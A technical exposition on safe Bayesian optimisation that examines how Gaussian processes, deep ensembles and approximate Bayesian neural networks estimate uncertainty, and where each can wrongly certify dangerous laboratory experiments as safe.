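In many systems, a neural network learns the coordinates. An encoder turns each molecule into a vector, called its embedding, and a decoder turns vectors back into molecules. The Gaussian process takes the vectors as input. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) search for molecules in a 256-dimensional embedding with a budget of 20,000 evaluations. Deep kernel learning also trains the encoder on the measured results.

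The certifier then evaluates vectors, which are decoded into the experiments the laboratory runs. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a guarantee for the vectors also holds for the experiments if the kernel depends only on distance and decoding preserves the distance between any two vectors. Every kernel value is then the same in both spaces, so μ, σ and the test result are too.

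The constraint must also apply to the vectors, so each vector must stand for one experiment with one margin. If the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe molecule the same vector, no amount of data will separate them. If the decoder returns a slightly different molecule from the one that was encoded, the program attaches a measured margin to an untested molecule.

Principal component analysis, a simple linear method, preserves distances among the experiments the program generates, because they all lie on one flat subspace. Earlier experiments may lie off that subspace. The program moves them onto it but keeps their measured margins, which may be wrong for the new positions.

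Neural encoders preserve distances only approximately. Wei and colleagues trained an encoder to preserve distances between maps of the electric field around the spinal cord. Distances before and after encoding had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary encoder. But the correlation summarizes many pairs, and one badly distorted pair is enough to cause an accident. In the worked example, the lower bound is −1.17 at a distance of 1 and just above 0 at a distance of 0.6. If an encoder shrinks a distance of 1 to 0.6, the certifier will pass an experiment it would otherwise have clearly refused.

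### A million candidates and a small error rate

Suppose a generator proposes a million molecules, of which 100,000 are unsafe, and the certifier passes one in every 1,000 unsafe molecules. It then passes 100 unsafe molecules. If it also passes half of the 900,000 safe ones, about 1 in 4,500 of the molecules that pass is unsafe. A laboratory that picked 50 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of including an unsafe one.

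The laboratory, however, picks the 50 molecules with the highest predicted potency. A chemical group that makes a molecule bind strongly to its target may also make it attack other proteins, so the 100 unsafe molecules may be the ones with the highest scores. If so, all 50 are unsafe, even though the certifier's error rate is exactly as stated. A bigger search makes this worse, because with ten million candidates and the same rates, 1,000 unsafe molecules pass and the laboratory still picks only 50. The search itself causes the problem, which is called feedback covariate shift when past results also determine which candidates come next.

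A uniform guarantee covers the top-scoring candidates too, and the β it requires grows surprisingly slowly. If g is itself a random draw from the Gaussian process, a standard formula that Wei and colleagues use in one of their proofs gives

β = √( 2 ln( N t² π² / 6δ ) )

for N candidates in round t. With δ = 0.05, the first round requires a β of 5.9 for a million candidates and 14.1 for all peptides of length 32. The number of candidates has grown by a factor of more than 10³⁵, but β has only a little more than doubled.

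The surrogate's errors must follow the assumed distribution out to 14 standard deviations. For a Gaussian process, the assumption about g guarantees this. For a neural network, a laboratory would have to check it, and none has enough data. Even to show with 95% confidence that a certifier passes at most one in 1,000 unsafe candidates, the laboratory would need about 3,000 candidates known to be unsafe, and the certifier would have to reject all of them.

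### Searching along lines

Kirschner and colleagues avoid a grid over the whole space by searching along one line at a time. Their algorithm, LineBO, draws a line through the best experiment so far, usually in a random direction, optimises along it, then repeats from the new best point. The safe version runs SafeOpt on each line, where a fine grid needs only a few hundred points however many settings the experiment has. It has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt, under the same assumptions about the kernel and the norm.

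The certified stretch on each line is as short as before, but a few steps of 0.6 are enough to cross the typical distance between two experiments in 20 dimensions. Finding the right direction becomes harder. In the worst case, according to the convergence proof for the version without constraints, halving the remaining gap to the optimum takes about twice as many lines if the function varies in 3 dimensions and about 700 times as many if it varies in 20. Convergence is much faster near a smooth optimum.

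Kirschner and colleagues used LineBO to tune up to 40 settings of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, a large X-ray source. In a test of the safe version, the pulse energy stayed above its required minimum. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, it exceeded the level that experts had reached before. The laser delivers a measurement in less than a second, whereas a chemistry laboratory might need years for 600 steps. The test left out the limit on electron losses because the loss monitors were unavailable.

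Safe line search can get stuck. If the safe set is U-shaped, a straight line from one arm to the other crosses unsafe territory, so LineBO may fail on a problem that SafeOpt could solve by going around the bend. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar problem at the edge of the safe set, where most random directions offer no safe improvement. In that paper's tests, LineBO needed about 80 times as much computation in 20 dimensions as in 2. *BOIDS* (2024), which proposes a rival line-based method, also reports that LineBO is uncompetitive with newer high-dimensional methods, despite its strong theory.

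### Trust regions and HdSafeBO

A trust region is a box around the best experiment so far. The program searches only inside the box, enlarges it after repeated successes and shrinks it after repeated failures. This keeps proposals close to the data, where σ is small, but it doesn't guarantee that they are safe, because the boundary between safe and unsafe experiments may run through the box.

Wei and colleagues combine a trust region with an embedding in their algorithm HdSafeBO. They first tested it on random functions with 1,000 inputs, of which only 40 mattered. SafeOpt could not expand its safe set from the starting points. HdSafeBO, using a 50-dimensional embedding, found better experiments than five other methods. 81% of its choices were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for the others. If the random functions had a variance of 1, as is usual in such tests, an experiment chosen at random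 would have been safe about 77% of the time. In that case, the other methods were no safer than chance, and HdSafeBO was only slightly safer.

HdSafeBO's safety test differs from the usual one. It requires each experiment to be safe with at least some chosen probability, and if that probability is below one half, an experiment can pass even though its predicted margin is negative. The test then uses the upper bound,

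μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ 0.

If the required probability is 10%, β is 1.28. A reactor run with a predicted margin of −3 degrees and a σ of 3 then has an upper bound of about 0.8, so it passes even though its predicted chance of overheating is 84%. For required probabilities above one half, the algorithm goes back to the lower bound.

In all their experiments, Wei and colleagues set β to 2 and used the upper bound. By their proposition, this guarantees each trial only a 2.3% chance of being safe. It also removes the protection that a Gaussian process normally gives far from the data. The upper bound there is strongly positive, so every unfamiliar experiment passes the safety check and only the trust region limits the search.

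The algorithm did much better in practice than this guarantee suggests. In one task, it had to make a simulated hand with 55 muscles turn a bottle upright, which involved 3,575 parameters, or 325 after embedding. HdSafeBO learned the task with fewer unsafe trials than competing algorithms. Its results hardly changed as β rose from 0 to 16, so the safety test probably excluded very little at the higher values. But removing the test entirely led to more unsafe choices early in the search.

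Wei and colleagues also used HdSafeBO to adjust spinal stimulation for a paralysed patient. Over a month, the algorithm recommended 441 of 504 trials, and control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three of its recommendations were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, though they caused no pain or injury. However, the search began with 132 trials of typical therapy settings and considered only configurations that fitted clinical experience. Wei and colleagues warn that the algorithm may make more unsafe choices on an unexplored problem. They are optimistic because a good share of experiments is safe anyway in many applications, but this is little help to a laboratory where most untried experiments are dangerous.

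### Good optimisers and valid certificates

Gaussian processes have proved much better at ordinary high-dimensional optimisation than most researchers expected. Hvarfner and colleagues argue that the obstacle was the assumed complexity of the function, not the number of settings. They use a prior that makes the length-scale grow with the square root of the number of settings, which cancels the growth in distances between experiments. At the prior's most likely length-scale, two random experiments have a correlation of about 0.14 whether there are 6 settings or 6,000. With this change, a standard Gaussian-process search came first or second on all five of their large test problems, which had 124 to 6,392 settings.

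The finding held up in *BO-Arena*, where Doumont and colleagues compared the method with five other leading ones on six problems and found that adding trust regions did not improve it. They see no compelling evidence that neural-network surrogates do better on problems with continuous settings, because earlier comparisons either left this method out or used a version that differed from the original. So for these problems, a large space alone is no reason to switch to a neural network.

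But these benchmarks score a method by the best value it finds and don't count unsafe trials. A search with 999 terrible trials and one excellent one scores very well, but a certifier has to be right about every experiment it passes.

The longer length-scale is a strong assumption about safety. With 6,392 settings, the prior peaks at a length-scale of about 16, although each setting runs only from 0 to 1. If the norm bound stays at 3, a single run with a margin of 2 then certifies any experiment that differs from it in up to 98 settings, even if each moves across its full range. Suppose one of those settings is a valve, and opening it halfway reduces the margin from 2 to 0. With the longer length-scale, that drop alone requires a norm of at least 65, so a bound of 3 is far too low. A certifier can't recover from such a mistake after a bad trial the way an optimiser can.

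Data may not correct a wrong length-scale either. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) fitted a Gaussian process to a random function of 50 variables whose true length-scale was 1, using a prior that peaked at one third. After 1,000 observations, the estimate was still at the prior's peak. A length-scale that is too short would make a certifier too cautious, but a prior that favours long length-scales could be just as hard to correct, and that error would be dangerous. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute good results at around 1,000 dimensions to searching near the best points found rather than to a surrogate that fits the function well. They also warn that two popular benchmarks have a simple structure that favours long length-scales.

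The clearest evidence that a model's prediction accuracy does not determine how well it optimises comes from linear models. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont and colleagues replaced the usual kernel with a linear one, after mapping the settings onto a sphere to keep the search from running straight to the edges of the space. This model matched the best methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 settings. Trained on 400 evenly spread points and tested on 100 others, it generally predicted worse than the usual kernel. On points that a search had chosen, the two predicted about equally well, perhaps because searches stay in small regions where a straight line is a good approximation. A linear model without the sphere mapping had nearly the same prediction errors as the one with it in both tests, but searched badly.

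The linear model would certify experiments too readily. With 60 settings, it has only 62 unknown coefficients, so 62 suitable noise-free measurements determine them all. After that, σ is 0 everywhere in the cube, and the model certifies every experiment with a positive predicted margin, however far it is from anything the laboratory has tried.

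## Deep ensembles: disagreement between networks as a safety margin

Unlike the linear model with 62 coefficients, a neural network usually has many more adjustable numbers, called weights, than the laboratory has results. Many different networks therefore fit the same results about equally well but give different predictions for untried experiments. A deep ensemble is a group of such networks. The average of their predictions serves as μ, and the spread of their predictions gives the epistemic part of σ. Ensembles are also popular as surrogates for optimisation because the networks can take molecules or sequences as input and there is no matrix K to invert.

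### Training and prediction

Researchers had long averaged the predictions of several neural networks to improve accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) tested whether this could also estimate uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*.

1. The laboratory sets up a network with two outputs for each experiment x, a predicted margin μₘ(x) and a noise variance σₘ²(x).
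2. A program gives the weights random starting values and shuffles the past results into a random order.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that for a measured margin y equals ½ ln σₘ² + (y − μₘ)² / 2σₘ², plus a constant.
4. It repeats all this with new random numbers until there are M networks. The recommended default is five.
5. It combines the networks into one prediction and one variance:

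μ = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)².

The penalty in step 3 is higher when a network underestimates its error. If a network predicts a standard deviation of 2 degrees and misses by 6 degrees, the penalty is about 5.2. If it had predicted a standard deviation of 6 degrees, the penalty would have been about 2.3.

The first term of σ² is the average noise and the second is the disagreement. For the reactor run with predictions of 4, 7, 8, 9 and 12 degrees, these terms are 2.25 and 6.8.

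Every network trains on all the data. Bagging, an older method, trains each network on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct results. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made predictions worse in their tests, and that random starting weights and random ordering of the data produced enough variety.

### What the disagreement measures

The networks in a deep ensemble share their data and design, so they differ only through the random numbers used in training. Training them this way does not guarantee that the spread of their predictions matches the actual error.

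Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, find that the spread of a deep ensemble of classifiers captures the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from training randomness, but not the part that comes from the choice of data. They measure epistemic uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the training examples new random weights and retrains the network. They prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, the bootstrap agrees with the usual Bayesian measure.

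The table shows the size of each part in four tasks. The last column combines the previous two columns into a rough estimate of how much of the total an ensemble captures.

| Task | Training examples | Data part ÷ training part | Ensemble ÷ training part | Ensemble's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
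| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

Jain and Bates think these results justify deep ensembles, because training randomness was the larger part in every task. But a laboratory's dataset is more likely to resemble the skin-lesion dataset, where the ensemble captured only about half the total. Their measure behaves roughly like a variance, so half the total corresponds to about 71% of the right σ. If the same held for the reactor, a β of 3 would give a safety margin of only about 2.1 standard deviations. The four tasks also used different kinds of network, so the small dataset may not be the only reason for the ensemble's low share.

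Neither part includes errors that all the networks share. The theory assumes that some setting of the weights describes the world correctly, which Jain and Bates concede is doubtful for deep networks. Suppose every past run used a feed rate below the point where the reaction begins to run away. All five networks fit the gentle slope in the records, and at a higher feed rate they all overestimate the margin by 10 degrees, predicting 14, 17, 18, 19 and 22 instead of 4, 7, 8, 9 and 12. The disagreement is still 6.8, but the lower bound at β = 2 rises from 2 degrees to 12. Training 50 more networks wouldn't help, because they would learn from the same records.

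### Far from the data, the ensemble can certify everything

A Gaussian process with a suitable prior does not certify unfamiliar experiments as safe, but most neural networks behave differently. They are usually built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

If we move away from an experiment in a straight line, the input to each first-layer unit changes linearly with the distance t, so each of these units switches on or off at most once. Their outputs consist of a few straight pieces, so units in the next layer can switch only a limited number of times, and the same holds for all later layers. After its last switch, network m is exactly linear along the line and predicts a margin of aₘ + bₘt.

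Let b be the average of the slopes bₘ and s their standard deviation. At large distances, μ is then close to bt, the disagreement is close to st, and

μ − βσ ≈ (b − βs) t.

The lower bound therefore keeps the same sign forever. If b is greater than βs, the certifier passes every experiment beyond some distance. The noise output can't prevent this, because in the recipe above its variance grows at most linearly with t. Its standard deviation therefore grows no faster than the square root of t and eventually becomes negligible.

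Suppose five networks all predict a margin of 2 at the last tested run, and their predictions beyond it have slopes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The table compares this ensemble with the Gaussian process from the one-measurement example, using β = 3 for both.

| Distance | Ensemble μ | Ensemble σ | Ensemble lower bound | Gaussian-process lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
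| 1 | 3 | 0.14 | 2.6 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.42 | 3.7 | −3.0 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.4 | 7.8 | −3.0 |
| 100 | 102 | 14 | 59.6 | −3.0 |

The ensemble's lower bound rises by 0.58 per unit of distance (0.53 if the variance formula divides by M − 1, as many programs do for small samples) because the predicted margin grows faster than the uncertainty. Every point beyond the tested run is therefore certified, and the certificate looks stronger the further the experiment is from the data. An ensemble like this would still pass a check that σ increases away from the data, since σ grows without limit.

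Raising β would fix the problem only in some directions. In this direction, any β above 7.1 would make the certifier reject all distant experiments. In another, the slopes might agree ten times as closely, and β would have to exceed 71. If the slopes were instead −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the lower bound would fall by about 3.2 per unit at β = 3, and the certifier would reject distant experiments as it should. Certification therefore depends on how closely the networks' slopes happen to agree where there are no data. With 20 settings there are many directions, and a search that favours high predicted yields among certified experiments may well end up in one where the networks agree by chance.

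*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses the same geometry to prove a similar result for classifiers, which compute a score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities. Far from the training data, the scores are linear, so the score with the steepest slope increasingly exceeds the others. In almost every direction, the probability of one class approaches 1, unless two classes have exactly the same slopes. If the score for "safe" gains 0.1 per unit on the score for "unsafe", starting from a tie, the network's confidence that the experiment is safe is 73% at a distance of 10 and 99.3% at 50. When all five networks in an ensemble favour "safe", their average confidence also approaches 1 and the disagreement disappears. If one of them favours "unsafe", the average confidence in "safe" approaches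 80%.

Hein and colleagues show that rescaling the scores afterwards can't solve the problem. They also prove that radial basis function networks, which add up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points, give every class nearly equal probability far from the data. These bumps have the same shape as the squared-exponential kernel. For ordinary networks, they add artificial noise images to the training and penalise confident answers on them. In their tests, this greatly reduced confidence far from the data. A laboratory could likewise train its networks to predict negative margins for invented experiments, but this would protect it only in the regions it had thought to include.

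The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. A pump has a maximum feed rate, so the last switch may lie outside the range of possible experiments, and the network's output can still change slope within that range. In *Deeply Uncertain*, Caldeira and Nord (2020) trained ten networks to estimate gravitational acceleration from simulated pendulum measurements, using training values between 5 and 15 metres per second squared. For higher values, the predictions flattened near the top of that range and never exceeded it, and the disagreement between networks grew far too little to cover the error.

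Flat predictions are also dangerous in a certifier. A laboratory that has done only safe runs has no record of a peak temperature above 150 °C. If its networks flattened out in the same way, they would predict a positive margin for every run, and only a large σ could make the certifier refuse one.

The ensemble did much better when Caldeira and Nord made the pendulum longer but kept the acceleration within the training range. Its calibration error, which can range from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (worst), was 0.026 for lengths within the training range, 0.017 for lengths up to 1.5 times the training maximum, and 0.035 for lengths up to twice the maximum. Two other neural-network methods had errors of 0.067 and 0.21 at the greatest lengths.

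### Larger networks can disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks can disagree less, even though more weights allow more ways to fit the same data. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and on small photographs, and varied both the width of the layers and the number of training examples. On the digits, disagreement fell as the networks grew, whatever the number of examples. On the photographs, it was low for large networks trained on few examples, where they had expected it to peak. The larger networks were generally more accurate, so checking accuracy would not have revealed that disagreement was too low.

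Fellaji and Pennerath then checked whether disagreement could separate familiar images from images of an unfamiliar kind. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance level. For the networks trained on photographs, the score fell below 0.5 when large networks had few examples and when small networks had many. A laboratory that used a modern architecture at the start of a campaign would have a large network and few examples.

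*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers an explanation based on averaging. The average predictions of groups of networks differ less from one another than the predictions of single networks do. If the networks are independent, the standard deviation of the group averages equals that of single networks divided by the square root of the group size. Suppose single networks predict a margin of 4 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. At β = 2, the lower bound is −1.2 and the run fails the safety check. Averages over groups of four have a standard deviation of 1.3, so the lower bound rises to 1.4 and the run passes, although the laboratory has learned nothing new about the reactor.

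Kirsch suggests that a wide network does something like averaging internally, because each layer adds up the contributions of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble in which each member is an average of several networks. To test the effect of explicit averaging, Kirsch trained 24 networks on photographs and averaged them in groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 12. Larger groups disagreed far less with each other about unfamiliar images of house numbers, and they were slightly worse at telling these from familiar images.

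To measure the effect of width, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. Average disagreement was 0.188 higher for clothing than for digits with the narrowest networks, but only 0.100 higher with the widest, which had 128 times as many units per hidden layer. The wide networks were still slightly better at ranking images by unfamiliarity, with an AUROC of 0.848 compared with 0.824. But because their difference in disagreement was about half as large, a β that worked for small networks may be too low for large ones.

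Kirsch also recovered much of the lost disagreement by extracting ten different subnetworks from a single wide network. This fits the explanation but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it. The subnetworks were also worse at detecting clothing than the wide network. These tests all involved classification, so they don't show how far disagreement shrinks when networks predict a quantity such as temperature. Kirsch's one regression test of this kind was a toy problem with four data points, in which group averages converged even in regions without data. Less disagreement would be harmless if errors shrank equally, but accuracy in the digit experiment stayed about the same.

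### Making the networks disagree on purpose

Several methods try to make the networks disagree more away from the training data without fitting that data worse. In *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) do this by making the weights large. Ordinary training often keeps weights small, which is called regularisation. Their method, DARE, trains each network to fit the data and rewards larger weights only while the training loss is below a chosen threshold.

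Most of the growth goes to weights that hardly affect the training data. For a linear model, de Mathelin and colleagues derive the variance of weight k across the ensemble as

max( C/sₖ² − wₖ², 0 ),

where sₖ² is the mean square of input k in the training data, wₖ is the weight that fits the data, and C grows with the loss the user tolerates. Suppose the inputs are deviations from the laboratory's usual settings, and C is 0.5. The amount of catalyst has barely changed in past runs, so its mean square is 0.01. With a fitted weight of 0.5, the formula gives a variance of about 50. If a new run changes the catalyst by one unit, the predictions scatter with a standard deviation of 7, and the certifier will probably refuse it.

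The feed rate has varied a lot and has a mean square of 1. Its fitted weight is 1, and the variance of that weight across the networks is 0, so the networks all predict the same effect of feed rate, even ten units beyond anything the laboratory has tried. DARE therefore gives good protection when a previously constant input begins to change, but in this linear model it gives none when a familiar input goes far beyond its old range. The ensemble can still certify everything in that direction.

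The main test was counting vehicles in traffic-camera images under three kinds of shift, with five networks in each ensemble. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on the shifted images, where lower is better.

| Shift | Plain ensemble | DARE |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras not used in training | 6.04 | 3.64 |
| A large bus blocking the view | 3.66 | 2.99 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 2.25 | 2.33 |

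DARE's score of 3.64 on the new cameras is a large improvement, since four other methods for increasing diversity scored between 5.05 and 6.24 (lower is better). DARE was slightly less accurate on familiar images, where the score worsened from 1.03 to 1.18. Its predictions for new cameras were still much less reliable than those for familiar ones.

DARE did not work directly on image classifiers because the step that turns scores into probabilities converts large scores into high confidence, which defeats the purpose of large weights. De Mathelin and colleagues replaced that step and trained with squared error. This raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.97 for networks trained on images of clothing and tested on digits, but a plain ensemble with the same replacement already reached 0.93. For networks trained on one set of photographs and tested on a similar set with other classes, DARE lowered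 the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.83.

### Requiring every network to respect the limit

The best case for ensembles comes from robotics. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm, SBSRL, that learns a policy, a rule for choosing a machine's next action. Each experiment is one episode under a chosen policy, and harmful events during the episode add to its cost. If d is the highest acceptable cost, the constraint function is

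g(policy) = d − expected total cost.

The algorithm keeps several models of how the machine responds to actions. Before each episode, it searches for a policy whose simulated cost stays within the limit in every model. It also requires the episode to provide enough new information, so the machine explores only when the most rewarding policy would provide too little.

For the reactor run with predictions of 4, 7, 8, 9 and 12 degrees, the same rule would use only the lowest prediction, and the run would pass because 4 is above 0. The usual test with β = 2 is stricter, giving a lower bound of 2.8 from the disagreement alone. With five networks, this test is always at least as strict, because none of five numbers can lie more than two standard deviations below their average. Checking every model is instead useful because it follows each one through the whole episode, in which small errors can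 build up from one step to the next.

The safety proof applies when the models are random functions drawn from a Gaussian process. With enough draws, at least one is probably close to the machine's true behaviour everywhere. In that case, a policy that is safe in every model by a small margin is also safe on the real machine. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this holds for all episodes of the campaign at once. The guarantee limits only the expected cost, so a single unlucky episode can still exceed the limit.

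The required number of draws is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where n is the number of variables that describe the machine's state, B is the norm bound, and φ is a positive number that grows as the required closeness increases. With B = 3 and δ = 0.05, a machine with one state variable needs at least 269 draws, and one with seven needs more than 10¹⁴. The tests with Gaussian processes used 30, so the theorem didn't strictly cover them either.

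The tasks were to swing up a simulated pendulum and a simulated pole on a cart, with five runs for each. The version closest to the theory broke no limits. A variant that drew new functions after each episode exceeded the cart's limit of 1.5 by an average of 0.025. The reported average and standard deviation are consistent with one of the five runs exceeding the limit by about 0.13 and the others staying within it. When the algorithm checked only the average model, it broke the limit in both tasks, which shows the value of taking uncertainty into account.

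For larger problems, the algorithm replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this version an empirical heuristic that its theorems do not cover, since nothing guarantees that any of the five networks is close to the truth. If the networks share an error, a policy can satisfy the safety constraints under all five and still be unsafe.

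In simulation, the ensemble version had no violations in any of five tasks, which included a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a race car. Each task had 25 runs, five from each of five starting models. A method that used the same kind of ensemble without added caution broke the limit in some tasks. In a separate test with the cart, five networks were enough to stay safe, and larger ensembles kept further from the limit but earned slightly less reward.

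If the 25 runs of a task were independent, seeing no violations would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 11% per run, at 95% confidence. For all 125 runs together, the limit would be 2.4%. The real uncertainty is larger because groups of five runs shared a starting model, and all the starting models for a task came from the same data.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a barrier of tyres to a target. The algorithm chose an action 60 times a second, based on 45 numbers describing the car's recent movements and commands. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. Over 75 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit and the car's performance improved. A version that checked only the average of the networks' cost estimates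 had higher costs during training.

Before the car's first episode, the networks trained on 25,000 recorded steps from a policy already known to be safe, because networks trained from scratch usually give poor uncertainty estimates at first. At 60 steps a second, that is about seven minutes of driving. A chemistry laboratory that completed one run an hour, day and night, would need almost three years to collect 25,000 results.

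## Bayesian neural networks: how the posterior is approximated and what survives

A Bayesian neural network gives every possible weight setting a probability, based on how plausible the setting was beforehand and how well it fits the data, whereas an ensemble of five networks includes only five of the many settings that fit a laboratory's results. A Gaussian process does the same for functions, with exact formulas for the result. Neural networks of ordinary size have no such formulas, so anyone who uses a Bayesian one has to approximate the probabilities, and a certifier built on it depends on how the approximation affects σ.

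### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

The laboratory first chooses a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over the weights θ. Usually each weight gets an independent normal distribution with a mean of 0. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the past results D to give the posterior,

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ),

where p(D | θ) is the probability of those results if the network with weights θ were correct. The predictive distribution for a new experiment x averages the predictions of all networks, weighted by their posterior probability:

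p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Its mean and standard deviation are the μ and σ in the test μ − βσ ≥ 0.

Suppose only three networks are possible, all equally plausible before any data. The reactor has been run once, and the measured margin was 10 degrees, with noise of 1 degree.

| Network | Its margin for the past run | Posterior probability | Its margin for the new run |
|---|---|---|---|
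| A | 10 | 61.8% | 8 |
| B | 11 | 37.5% | 4 |
| C | 13 | 0.7% | −6 |

For the new run, μ is 6.4 and the epistemic part of σ is 2.2, so the lower bound at β = 2 is 2.0. Network C has a very low posterior probability but accounts for 22% of the variance. Without it, the lower bound would rise to 2.6. An approximation that omits unlikely networks therefore makes a certifier less conservative.

The prior over the weights plays the same role as the kernel in a Gaussian process, but it is harder to judge. A chemist can say whether a length-scale of 5 °C is reasonable, but a variance of 1 for every weight has no physical meaning. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that this common choice gives the outputs of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units a prior standard deviation of about 1,000, for data scaled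 to a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each weight's variance by the number of inputs to its layer avoids the problem.

The network's architecture and prior also affect its uncertainty estimates. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) gives a toy example in which uncertainty grew with every added layer and with wider layers, and collapsed when the prior variance was too small. A laboratory that changes its network's architecture therefore also changes its safety margin.

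### What each method computes

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior probability is high. The program gives the ball a random push, follows it for many small steps, records where it ends up and pushes again. A random acceptance test corrects for the errors of the small steps. With enough time, the recorded positions are distributed according to the true posterior. Every step requires a gradient computed from all the data, and it is hard to tell how long is enough. Foong and colleagues ran HMC only on networks with one or two hidden layers, because they could not be sure that it had converged on larger ones.

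Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, in which every weight has its own normal distribution, independent of all the others. Training adjusts the means and variances to maximise

Σ E_q[ log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) ] − KL(q ‖ p).

The sum rewards networks that fit the data, and the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises a q that strays far from the prior.

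Monte Carlo dropout, which is simpler still, switches off units at random during both training and prediction. The laboratory runs the same network many times on one experiment, and the spread of the predictions is the epistemic part of σ.

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and uses a matrix of second derivatives to measure how sharply the posterior falls off around the trained weights. The inverse of that matrix is the covariance Σ of the weights. The variance of a predicted margin is then d(x)ᵀ Σ d(x), where d(x) describes how the prediction changes with each weight. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) emphasise in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that this needs no retraining.

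A last-layer method freezes all the weights except those in the final layer. The earlier layers turn an experiment x into a list of features φ(x), and the prediction is linear in those features. Its variance is φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x), where Σ is the covariance of the final layer's weights, a much smaller matrix than the covariance of all the network's weights.

The table compares the costs for a network with 50,000 weights, 128 of them in the last layer.

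| Method | Numbers to store | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 50,000 per sample, for hundreds of samples | Many passes through all the data for each sample |
| Mean-field | 100,000 | One training run with random weights |
| Dropout | 50,000 | One ordinary training run, then many predictions per experiment |
| Laplace, all layers | 2.5 billion (about 10 gigabytes) | One ordinary training run and a very large matrix |
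| Laplace, last layer | About 16,000, plus the network | One ordinary training run and a small matrix |

Because the full Laplace matrix is so large, programs often keep only its diagonal, which again treats the weights as independent.

The last-layer method takes little compute because it leaves out uncertainty about the features. As a result, after 128 suitable noise-free measurements, σ is 0 even for experiments that the frozen layers represent badly. The linear model with 62 coefficients that Doumont and colleagues used for optimisation can lose all its uncertainty in the same way.

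### Too confident between two groups of experiments

Suppose the laboratory has run its reactor with cold coolant and with warm coolant but never in between. If the catalyst is most active at intermediate temperatures, the dangerous runs lie in that gap, so σ should be larger there than at the cold or warm runs.

For networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, Foong and colleagues prove that two of the popular approximations can't do this properly. Let p and q be two experiments that differ only in coolant temperature, on either side of the value that the program codes as 0 (usually the average). For any experiment r on the line between them that is closer to 0 than both, a mean-field network must satisfy

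Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q),

where f is the predicted margin. The same limit holds on any line through the origin. Dropout is even more restricted, at least in the usual version that never drops the inputs. Its variance in the gap can't exceed the larger of the two variances at the ends.

The proof for dropout is short. The first layer's weights are fixed, and the weights on the hidden units vary independently, so their variances add up:

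Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) ψ(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b).

Here aᵢ(x) is the input to unit i, which is linear in x, ψ is the ReLU, wᵢ is the weight on the unit's output and b is a constant offset. Each squared term is flat up to some point and then rises like a parabola. A sum of such curves cannot be low at both groups of data and higher in the gap between them. In the true posterior the weights are correlated, so their effects can cancel at both groups without cancelling in between.

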